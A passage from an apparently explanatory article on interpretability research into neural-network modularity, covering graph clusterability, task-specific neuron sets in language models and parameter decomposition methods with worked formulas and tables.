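| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.840 | 1.997 | 9 of 10 |

Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were *less* clusterable than every one of their shuffles. (These networks also classified only about 42% of new images correctly.)

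The differences are often statistically clear but small. Dividing by four gives the average share of a group's edge strength that leaves the group. For Fashion-MNIST without dropout, this share is 47% in the trained networks and 50% in the shuffled ones. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The 2021 paper used twelve groups and 50 shuffles. Its results were similar for MLPs trained without a penalty on the size of their weights. Most or all of the pruned networks passed the test with four, seven or ten groups, but none of the 40 passed with two. Results were mixed for convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters. No small convolutional network beat its shuffles after pruning, but six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, each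 beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles, though sometimes by very little. In ResNet-50, about 34.4% of a group's edge strength left the group, compared with 34.9% in the shuffled copies.

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version of the task, both digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favor processing each half separately. Pruned networks trained on the addition task had a mean n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. On the matching task the gap was much smaller, 8.92 against 9.04. This fits the hypothesis, but another test went against it. If separate regions handled separate kinds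 of input, networks trained on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either alone, but their n-cuts fell in between.

An experiment with random images and random labels is harder to reconcile with the idea that clusters are sub-tasks. When there were too many images to memorise, the pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the researchers cut the number to 3,000, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than every one of their shuffles. Their mean n-cut with four groups was 1.880, the same as for Fashion-MNIST. Learning evidently arranges the weights into weak clusters even when the labels are random and there are no sub-tasks for the clusters to match.

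### What the graph leaves out

The graph ignores biases, the signs of weights and the inputs the network receives. A neuron that never becomes active counts as much as one that is often active if their weights are equally large, and a link that excites the next neuron counts the same as one that suppresses it. Some large weights may also be side effects of superposition that serve no useful function.

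Even the sizes of the weights are partly arbitrary, because ReLU allows neurons to be rescaled. In the six-neuron example, multiplying the incoming weights of $a_2$ by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten raises the n-cut of the two chains from 0.33 to 0.48. The network still computes the same function, but it is less modular by this measure. Filan and colleagues point out this problem and correct for it when they train networks to form clusters, because training could otherwise lower the n-cut just by rescaling neurons.

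### Testing the clusters for function

In a companion paper, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, the same group (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the clusters do separate jobs. They built some graphs from weights and others from correlations between neurons' activity. They then divided each cluster into single-layer slices and compared each slice with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

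One of their tests measured a slice's importance by removing it and recording the loss of accuracy. More slices than expected ranked near the top of their comparison groups, but the typical slice did not. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and clustered by its weights, most slices mattered less than neurons picked at random. The average importance score was 0.68, where 1 means no different from a random group.

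They also tested for coherence, meaning that a slice's neurons deal with related things. For each slice, they generated an image that excited its neurons as strongly as possible, because one image should strongly excite a whole group only if its neurons respond to related features. Slices usually did better on this test than random groups. In VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, the advantage for clusters based on weights was about 9%. However, the slices were not specialised by class. If a slice handled trucks, for example, removing it should harm recognition of trucks much more than recognition of cats. In every network they tested this way, removing a slice harmed the classes more evenly, on average, than removing a random group did.

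So the clusters carry some information about function, at least for visual features. But the tests cut the clusters into slices by layer, so they can't show whether a cluster's parts in different layers work together on one job, which was the interesting question. Clusters based on activity also did about as well as those based on weights, so the weights had no special advantage as a guide to function.

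It is also unclear what "the same function" should mean for two neurons. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, distinguish neurons that respond to similar inputs (upstream similarity) from neurons that have similar effects on the output (downstream similarity). Two neurons that both respond to a loop at the top of a digit are similar upstream, but they differ downstream if one raises the score for 8 and the other lowers the score for 1.

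The researchers trained 249 usable networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and measured similarity between neurons in eight ways. The upstream measures used the neurons' joint activity across images, or their sensitivity to changes in the pixels. The downstream measures used the neurons' effects on the network's outputs, or how their effects on its error interacted. For each measure, the researchers looked for the grouping with the highest modularity score, a standard quantity in network science:

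$$Q = \sum_g \left(e_g - a_g^2\right)$$

$e_g$ is the share of all link strength that lies inside group $g$, and $a_g$ is the share of all link ends attached to the group, so $a_g^2$ is the share expected inside the group by chance. The links here are similarities rather than weights.

Upstream measures usually produced similar groupings of neurons to one another, as did downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. They differed only slightly less in trained networks than in random ones. A weight graph can't be used to choose between them because it treats incoming and outgoing weights alike.

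Dropout raised the modularity score more than the other forms of regularisation that Lange and colleagues tried, although they had predicted that it would lower modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of groups barely changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that the network could still work when some were switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why dropout lowered the n-cuts in the earlier experiments. If so, the scores of the most clusterable networks in the table above partly reflect redundancy rather than a division of labour.

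### How much separation function requires

The most serious objection comes from networks whose structural clusters are known in advance. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) uses the two-half design described earlier, in which each half receives one digit. The network must return one of the two digits, depending on whether they have the same parity. In principle, each half can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even, so the task is well suited to specialisation.

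Each half had 100 densely connected neurons, with a fraction $p$ of the 10,000 possible links in each direction between them. For this design the modularity score works out as

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

which runs from 0, when every cross-link is present, to 0.5, when there are none.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small readout to see which digits it could identify from each half, checked which half contained the weights most useful for recognising each digit, and examined how far each half's activity depended on its own digit. On the readout and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than 100 cross-links in each direction. The measure based on useful weights began to rise earlier, but rose only slightly until $Q$ reached about 0.4. At $Q = 0.35$, where about 15% of all links cross between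 the halves, a network could have almost no specialisation.

That standard is very demanding, since only about 1% of the links cross the boundary at $Q = 0.49$. In the Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout, 47% of a group's edge strength crossed its boundary. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts links and the other adds up weights, and the number of groups differs. Still, the clusters found in ordinary networks are much less separated than the halves that specialised.

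Béna and Goodman (2025) confirmed the pattern in a fuller study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, using halves of 25 neurons, and showed that structure is only one of several influences on specialisation. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits tended to be the same, because recognising one then helps with the other. When both halves could see both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits alone. Specialisation also changed during a single run, and with many cross-links it collapsed as soon as the halves began to communicate. A fixed grouping of neurons can't represent a division of labour that lasts for only part of the computation.

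Béna and Goodman imposed a structure and tested whether function followed it, whereas Filan and colleagues looked for structure that had formed during training. Béna and Goodman's task was also simple, and they acknowledge that functional groups might exist that don't line up with the two halves. The objection therefore shows that moderately separated clusters of weights are poor evidence for modules, but not that trained networks lack them.

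### Later uses

Recent work on ordinary networks has not found cleaner clusters. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues adapted spectral clustering to single weight matrices and measured the share of squared weight that stayed inside the clusters. With two clusters in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the share was 0.6, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

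This kind of graph is also harder to define for transformers. Almost any rotation of the residual stream leaves the model's computation unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match, so the weight between a neuron and a single coordinate of the stream has no fixed size. Multiplying the output weights of one MLP layer by the input weights of a later one gives direct connections between neurons, and rotation doesn't change their strength. But attention layers lie in between, and they have no neurons to serve as nodes.

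Researchers still use this approach, but mostly on small networks that they train to be modular. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), for example, uses jumps in the list of Laplacian eigenvalues to count modules. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, consider spectral clustering impractical for large networks because it requires computing eigenvectors and choosing the number of clusters beforehand. They found that Louvain, a faster method that searches for a high $Q$, wrongly split modules between layers. Their modified version merges groups when this improves both how isolated the groups are in the weights and how well they match groups of neurons with correlated activity.

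Soligo and colleagues then tested the groups by intervening on a small network that steered an agent around a three-dimensional grid. Disabling one group reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. The network had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and its training had penalised long connections, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks. The clustering only suggested which neurons to disable, and the evidence that the group had a particular function came from disabling it.

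## Groups of neurons that serve one kind of task

Some researchers start from a task instead of clustering. They find the neurons or weights that a network needs for it, do the same for other tasks, and compare the sets. Then they remove one task's set and test the network on the other tasks. A set can span several layers, so this method can find modules that don't follow the divisions of the architecture.

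### Double dissociation

The reasoning comes from neuropsychology, which studies how brain damage affects the mind. A patient may lose language after a stroke but still be able to do arithmetic. Both abilities could still depend on one shared system if language is more fragile, so that moderate damage affects it first. A second patient with poor arithmetic and intact language rules out this explanation, because each ability would have to be more fragile than the other. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation.

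*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with damage confined to the brain's language areas. These people had badly impaired language, but their arithmetic, reasoning and understanding of other people's beliefs stayed largely intact. In a neural network, researchers can choose the damage and repeat it on identical copies.

### Masks over single weights

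In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber used an early version of the method to look for sets of weights. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then trained a mask of ones and zeros that keeps only the weights needed for one part of the task.

Training works by small adjustments, which a choice between one and zero doesn't allow. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave each weight $w_i$ an adjustable number $l_i$. At each training step they drew two random numbers, $U_1$ and $U_2$, between 0 and 1 and computed

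$$s_i = \sigma\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right), \qquad b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 1. The network runs with the weights $b_i w_i$, so each weight stays in with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, which starts at 0.9. When training adjusts $l_i$, it treats $b_i$ as the smooth value $s_i$. A penalty proportional to the sum of all the $l_i$ pushes out weights that the task doesn't need. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. The mask has to consist of ones and zeros because intermediate values could rescale the weights and build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

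One experiment tested whether different operations use different weights. A network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result, with the same input and output neurons for both operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation. When only the addition weights were kept, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

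Another experiment tested whether a network reuses weights when it has to do the same thing twice. The network had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. The results for an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input in steps, were:

| Weights left in | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only those needed for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
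| Only those needed for $c+d$ | 1% | 100% |
| All except those needed for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

This is an almost perfect double dissociation between two learned copies of the same operation, addition. A double dissociation can therefore show that two tasks use separate parts, but not that those parts do different things. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing in these experiments depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network would have to route both pairs of numbers to the same weights without changing how it represents the numbers.

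They also found weights that served a single class of image. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing the weights needed only for one class sharply reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues, by contrast, found that their clusters of neurons were not specialised by class. Both results can be right, because two functions can use the same neuron through different weights.

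The masks were stable, and two masks trained for the same purpose overlapped by 93% on average. But each mask removes all the unneeded weights together, which is the weaker of the two removal tests described earlier. A search might still find that removing only some of those weights harms performance.

### Language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this approach to language models, using a test that neuroscientists use to find a person's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the units whose activity rose most for sentences. A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after one transformer block (an attention layer and an MLP layer). Setting the top 1% of units to zero made the models continue "The quick brown fox" with nonsense, whereas zeroing the same number of random units had little effect. Zeroing even the top 0.125%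 clearly lowered scores on language tests, on average across ten models.

This is only half of a double dissociation, because a model without these units can't understand a question in words and so fails every task that comes as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that language therefore can't be separated from other abilities in these models the way it can in the brain. They also searched ten models for units specialised for demanding reasoning, which they found in only three, and for units specialised for reasoning about other people's beliefs, which they found in only four.

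The language result has another weakness. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Selecting units by the difference in their activity is likely to pick these, and setting them to zero can break a model regardless of their function. The comparison with random units doesn't rule this out, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew those units from what was left after the selection.

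Later work by some of the same researchers strengthens the doubt. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found that removing the units selected for mathematics often harmed reasoning about beliefs more than removing the units selected for beliefs did. Removing low-activity units sometimes did more damage than removing highly active ones.

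### Forty-six tasks and attribution patching

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used MLP neurons, which are more plausible units than coordinates of the residual stream because of the nonlinearity. Their 46 tasks cover language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain, although many of the individual tasks have not been tested on people's brains. The six models have 24 to 123 billion weights and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

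Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". To measure a neuron's importance directly, one would copy its value from one run into the other and see how far the model's preference shifts between the two answers. Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.8 million MLP neurons, so testing each one in turn would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once:

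$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity and $m$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. The first factor measures how differently the neuron responds to the two prompts, and the second measures how sensitive the preference is to that neuron. If a neuron's activity is 2 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the sensitivity is 0.1, its score is 0.15. A neuron that distinguishes the two words perfectly but has no influence on the verb scores zero. The estimate assumes that $m$ changes linearly with the neuron's activity, so it needs to be checked by changing that activity directly and measuring $m$.

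For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap of two sets as the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When a clustering procedure sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

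They then took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a different task, replaced each neuron's value with the value it would have had on the other prompt of the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Drop on its own tasks, using its neurons | Drop on other domains' tasks, using its neurons | Drop on its own tasks, using other domains' neurons |
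|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The two right-hand columns show the results for both directions of a double dissociation. The result is clearest for language. For social reasoning, the difference is not statistically significant in either direction. Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, so it dominates the 25.9-point average. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

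The size of the drops also depends on how the neurons are disrupted. Values from the other prompt remove information and also push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also replaced the neurons' values with averages, which removes information without adding a false signal. The same-domain drops then shrank by about two thirds or more, to 6.2 points for language, 8.0 for formal reasoning, 1.8 for physical reasoning and 1.9 for social reasoning. The effects were still larger within domains than across them, but the model could solve most physical and social problems without the information in these neurons.

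The neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the middle and late layers, but each domain uses largely different neurons there. Language neurons are also common in early layers. If these groups are modules, they span multiple layers, and each layer contains parts of several modules. Han and colleagues disrupted each group in every layer at once, so their experiment doesn't show whether a group's parts in different layers carry out one computation together or do similar jobs separately.

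### Controls for the prompts

Tasks in one domain also resemble each other on the surface. Social problems mention people and feelings, for instance, and physical ones mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways and clustered the tasks by each measure. The best measure, which used a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, had an agreement score of 0.39 with the four domains, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. A simple comparison of vocabulary scored 0.12.

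Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap in a regression that controlled for each kind of similarity. The coefficient was 0.14 after controlling for sentence meaning, and between 0.38 and 0.47 after controlling for each of the other three measures. Similar meaning may therefore account for a good part of the pattern, but not all of it.

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which is good at the language tasks but fails at almost all the reasoning tasks, where it usually gives the same answer to both prompts in a pair. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, a weaker effect than in any of the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the effect was barely detectable. The prompts alone therefore don't produce the full pattern. But a model that gives the same answer to both prompts has little correct behaviour for attribution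 patching to trace, so the comparison can't show how much of the structure in a capable model comes from its reasoning.

A further concern is that the physical tasks may share neurons because they share a format. In the addition experiment, the two sums used separate weights only because their inputs and outputs were separate. Seven of the nine physical tasks have the same layout, with two solved examples followed by a new case. Comparing paired prompts cancels out neurons that respond only to the layout, but it may keep neurons that turn a judgement into one of two answer words. Han and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since arithmetic problems written in digits and in words use many of the same neurons.

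### The top 0.1% and the rest

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons. More than three quarters of each set is different, so a domain doesn't have one fixed group of neurons. Tasks from different domains share about 6%, which is small but far above what random sets of this size would share. The gap between domains also narrows as the sets grow:

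| Share of neurons in each set | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Expected overlap of two random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues take this to mean that the strongest neurons are specialised and weaker neurons serve many tasks. They may be right, but a network with no separate groups could produce the same pattern. Suppose the importance of ten neurons runs from 10 down to 1 for task A and from 1 up to 10 for task B. Removing the two neurons that matter most for A removes 35% of the total importance for A and 5% for B, and removing the top two for B does the reverse. This is a double dissociation between sets that don't overlap, even though importance changes gradually across the ten neurons and the middle ones serve both tasks about equally.

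If we take the top five neurons for A instead, the losses are 73% for A and 27% for B, so the contrast weakens, as it does in the real models. In Qwen2.5-32B, disrupting the top 0.05% of neurons lowered performance by 15.0 points within domains and 1.2 across them. With the top 5%, the drops were 43.0 and 16.6 points. To tell modules from a gradient, we would measure each neuron's importance for every task and check whether the neurons form distinct groups or are spread evenly between the tasks. Comparing sets of top neurons can't show this, because the cutoff discards the neurons in between.

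A set of important neurons may also be too small to do the task. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that are sufficient as well as necessary. They treated a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers, ranked the connections with a refined form of attribution patching, and kept just enough of them to recover 85% of the model's performance. These circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of the connections on average, depending on the task. When they selected whole heads and MLP layers instead, the circuits contained about a quarter of the model. Selecting single coordinates of what those parts write to the residual stream didn't make the circuits much smaller. Han and colleagues' top 0.1% includes only MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, so it misses the attention heads and anything the neurons computed at earlier positions, such as the fact that "keys" is plural.

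### Who chooses the domains

Han and colleagues set the number of groups to four because they had started with four domains, and another list of tasks might divide differently. Hanna and colleagues tested the distinction that *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) draws between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason and to achieve things in the world). They compared five tasks of each kind in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

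The first comparison was the overlap between circuits. The second was how well one task's circuit performs another task. If $m$ is the full model's score on a task, $m_\emptyset$ its score when it runs entirely on altered input, and $m_C$ its score when only circuit $C$ receives the correct signals, then the circuit recovers a share

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median share recovered by the other task's circuit |
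|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Measured by overlap, the circuits for formal tasks hardly form a group. They do form one by the second measure, in that they help more with other formal tasks than with functional ones, but they typically recover only about a tenth of the performance. Overlap was clearest among tasks of a narrower kind. Three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects in a text had an average overlap of 0.27, and the overlap between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country was 0.43.

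Every circuit also included every MLP layer. This is consistent with the separation that Han and colleagues found, because two tasks can use different neurons in the same layer. Circuits made of whole layers are therefore too coarse to show that separation.

Differences also appear between tasks that most people would put in a single domain. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, studied six instructions about the form of an answer, such as using no commas, adding a title or writing in capital letters. They compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. For one neuron or head $c$ at a time, they copied the trained version's weights into the base model and measured

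$$E(c) = \text{average over inputs } x \text{ of } \frac{F_a(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{trained}}, x) - F_a(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F_a(M_{\text{trained}}, x) - F_a(M_{\text{base}}, x)}$$

$F_a$ measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer matches a direction associated with following the instruction. A score of 1 means copying this one component closes the whole gap between the two models.

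The top heads and neurons for the six instructions overlapped little. When Sun and colleagues copied over the 2,000 neurons found for one instruction, performance usually improved most on that instruction and partially on others. The heads and neurons for instruction following can therefore be divided further into sets that are partly specific to each instruction, and how far to divide them depends on how finely the researcher defines the tasks.

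The components identified also depend on the type of intervention. For the capital-letters instruction, copying activity between the two models pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, whereas copying weights pointed to neurons in early layers. Sun and colleagues interpret the early neurons as the source of the signal and the heads as collecting it and passing it on. If that is right, neurons or heads that only relay what others have computed can rank highly by activity.

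### Functions that share neurons

All the neuron-level comparisons assume that separate functions use separate neurons, and superposition breaks that assumption. Take two neurons that carry two signals, $p$ and $q$:

$$z_1 = p + q, \qquad z_2 = p - q$$

Later layers can recover both signals exactly, since $p = (z_1 + z_2)/2$ and $q = (z_1 - z_2)/2$. A task that depends on $p$ and a task that depends on $q$ need both neurons equally, so the two tasks have the same set of neurons, and setting either neuron to zero damages both tasks. However, replacing the values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ with $q$ and $-q$ removes $p$ and leaves $q$ intact. The two functions can therefore be separated along directions that combine the neurons.

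Low overlap between tasks is therefore better evidence of separate computation than high overlap is of shared computation. If two tasks depend on different neurons, at least part of their computation is separate. Tasks that depend on the same neurons may share a computation or use separate computations that run through those neurons, and removing whole neurons can't distinguish these cases. The 6% of top neurons that tasks from different domains share could reflect either case.

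## Splitting a network's weights into components

Parameter decomposition writes a network's full list of weights, $\theta$, as a sum of equally long lists called parameter components. This lets it separate two functions that share a weight. If a weight of 5 contributes 2 to one function and 3 to another, one component can hold the 2 and another the 3. Removing whole neurons, or masking weights with ones and zeros, can't separate these functions because each weight is either kept or deleted in full. A component can also have nonzero entries in any layer, head or neuron, so its boundaries needn't follow the architecture.

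There are infinitely many ways to write a network's weights $\theta$ as a sum. Parameter decomposition searches for one in which any single input needs only a few components. It assumes that the weights of separate mechanisms add up to $\theta$. A small group of researchers, first at Apollo Research and then at the interpretability company Goodfire, published three versions of the method between January 2025 and April 2026.

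### Attribution-based decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Training adjusts the components $P_c$ towards three goals: they should add up to $\theta$, each input should need few of them, and each component should be simple, meaning it occupies few layers and few independent directions within each weight matrix.

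The second goal requires an estimate of how much each component matters on a given input. For a network with a single output $f$, APD uses

$$A_c(x) = P_c \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x \mid \theta)$$

APD scores each component by multiplying it by the gradient $\nabla_\theta f$. As in attribution patching, this estimates how much removing the component would change the output. APD then sums only the $k$ components with the largest scores, runs the network with that sum as its weights, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original.

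APD worked on toy networks. One stored five features in two dimensions, and APD found a component for each feature. Another computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so each function used several neurons and each neuron helped compute several functions. APD found components that matched the functions, even when the neurons were split across two layers.

### Stochastic decomposition

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) identified three faults in APD. First, it uses a lot of memory because every component is as large as the whole network. Ten thousand components for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. Second, the user must choose $k$ in advance, and APD found the right components only within a narrow range of settings. Third, APD relies on gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change and may poorly predict the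 effect of removing a component. For example, if an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, tiny changes to its scores do almost nothing, although a large change could redirect the head's attention.

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), appeared in June 2025. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which need only two vectors each. Instead of using $k$ and the gradient, it learns the causal importance scores described earlier, one for every subcomponent on every input. It tests the scores during training by removing a random share of whatever they mark as unneeded and checking whether the output stays the same.

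On the toy networks for storing features, SPD recovered the directions almost perfectly and their lengths to within about 3%, whereas APD's components were about 10% too short. SPD also decomposed a three-layer version of the 100-function network, which APD could not do.

The two methods gave different results for the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream in the 100-function network. APD split it into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD treated the whole matrix as a single mechanism used on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD's result came from a bad choice of $k$, but they had been unsure of the correct answer beforehand. The "known" mechanisms of a toy network can therefore be debatable, which makes a match with them somewhat weaker evidence than it first appears.

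### Adversarial decomposition, step by step

Random removal is a weak test when a network has thousands of subcomponents. If each unneeded one keeps a random share between 0 and 1, the average share is very close to one half on every draw. Training then almost never includes a case where nearly all the unneeded subcomponents are gone, or where the removed ones all pushed the output the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without further protection, a deliberate search could find removals that left the output worse than random guessing. Their third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes such a search in training.

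Each weight matrix $W^l$ becomes a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W^l = \sum_c \vec U^l_c\,(\vec V^l_c)^\top + \Delta^l$$

The vector $\vec V_c$ determines what a subcomponent reads from the matrix's input, and $\vec U_c$ determines what it writes to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The subcomponents and the remainder $\Delta^l$ add up exactly to the original matrix. The remainder's causal importance is defined as zero, so the network should work without it. A penalty on its squared entries keeps it small.

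A second neural network, the causal importance function, produces the scores. It takes the inputs to all the weight matrices at every position in the text and returns a score $g_{t,c}$ for each subcomponent $c$ at each position $t$. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has, and it can use information from later tokens, which the language model cannot. A network this powerful could in principle select any set of subcomponents that happens to give the right output, so the removal tests have to ensure that the selection reflects the language model's own computation.

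For those tests, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_{t,c} = g_{t,c} + (1 - g_{t,c})\,r_{t,c}, \qquad r_{t,c} \in [0,1]$$

A score of 1 fixes the mask at 1, so the subcomponent stays in full. A score of 0 allows any mask from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.4 allows any from 0.4 to 1. The masked matrix at position $t$ is then

$$W'^{\,l}_t = \sum_c m_{t,c}\,\vec U^l_c\,(\vec V^l_c)^\top + m_{t,\Delta}\,\Delta^l$$

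and VPD runs the language model with these matrices in place of the originals. It measures the error as the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, which is zero only if the predictions are identical.

For random masks, VPD draws each number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial masks, it uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts $r$ to increase the error. A thorough search at every training step would be too slow, so VPD makes only three adjustments per step and carries the result over to the next. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a fresh search.

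Two penalties keep training from settling on the easiest solution, which is to give every subcomponent a score of 1 and remove nothing. The importance penalty averages $|g_{t,c}|^p$ over positions and sums the results over all subcomponents. During training, $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4. A score of 0.1 contributes only 0.01 at the start but about 0.40 at the end, so training pushes small scores toward zero more strongly as it goes on.

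The frequency penalty deals with a subtler problem, in which one rank-one piece does two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent is needed at 1,000 positions in a batch, 500 for each job. The importance penalty is the same if it splits into two subcomponents that are each needed at 500, so nothing encourages the split. The frequency penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_t |g_{t,c}|^p$$

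where the inner sum runs over every position in the batch. With scores of 0 and 1, the single subcomponent costs $1000 \times \log_2 1001 \approx 9{,}967$, and the pair costs $2 \times 500 \times \log_2 501 \approx 8{,}969$. Splitting is now about 10% cheaper. Bushnaq and colleagues settled on this formula largely by trial and aren't confident that it is the best one. They still saw signs of the problem in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when its input matched $\vec V_c$ and another when the input pointed the opposite way.

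Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors, the two penalties and the penalty on the remainder. It adjusts the subcomponents and the causal importance function together but leaves the original model unchanged.

### One forward pass with three subcomponents

Take a network with one weight matrix, two inputs and two ReLU neurons, whose activities are the network's outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4.1 & -2 \\ 1 & -6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

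The matrix gives $Wx = (6.2, -4)$, and ReLU turns this into the output $(6.2, 0)$. Suppose VPD has found three subcomponents, A, B and C, and a small remainder with 0.1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. For this input, they work out as follows:

| Part | Reads ($\vec V$) | Writes ($\vec U$) | $\vec V^\top x$ | Contribution | Importance $g$ | Random $r$ | Mask $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
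| A | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 2 | (6, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, −4) | 1 | (0, −4) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | (1, −2) | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Remainder | – | – | – | (0.2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With these masks, the neurons receive $(6, 0) + 0.6\,(0, -4) + 0.5\,(0.2, 0) = (6.1, -2.4)$, and the output is $(6.1, 0)$, an error of only 0.1.

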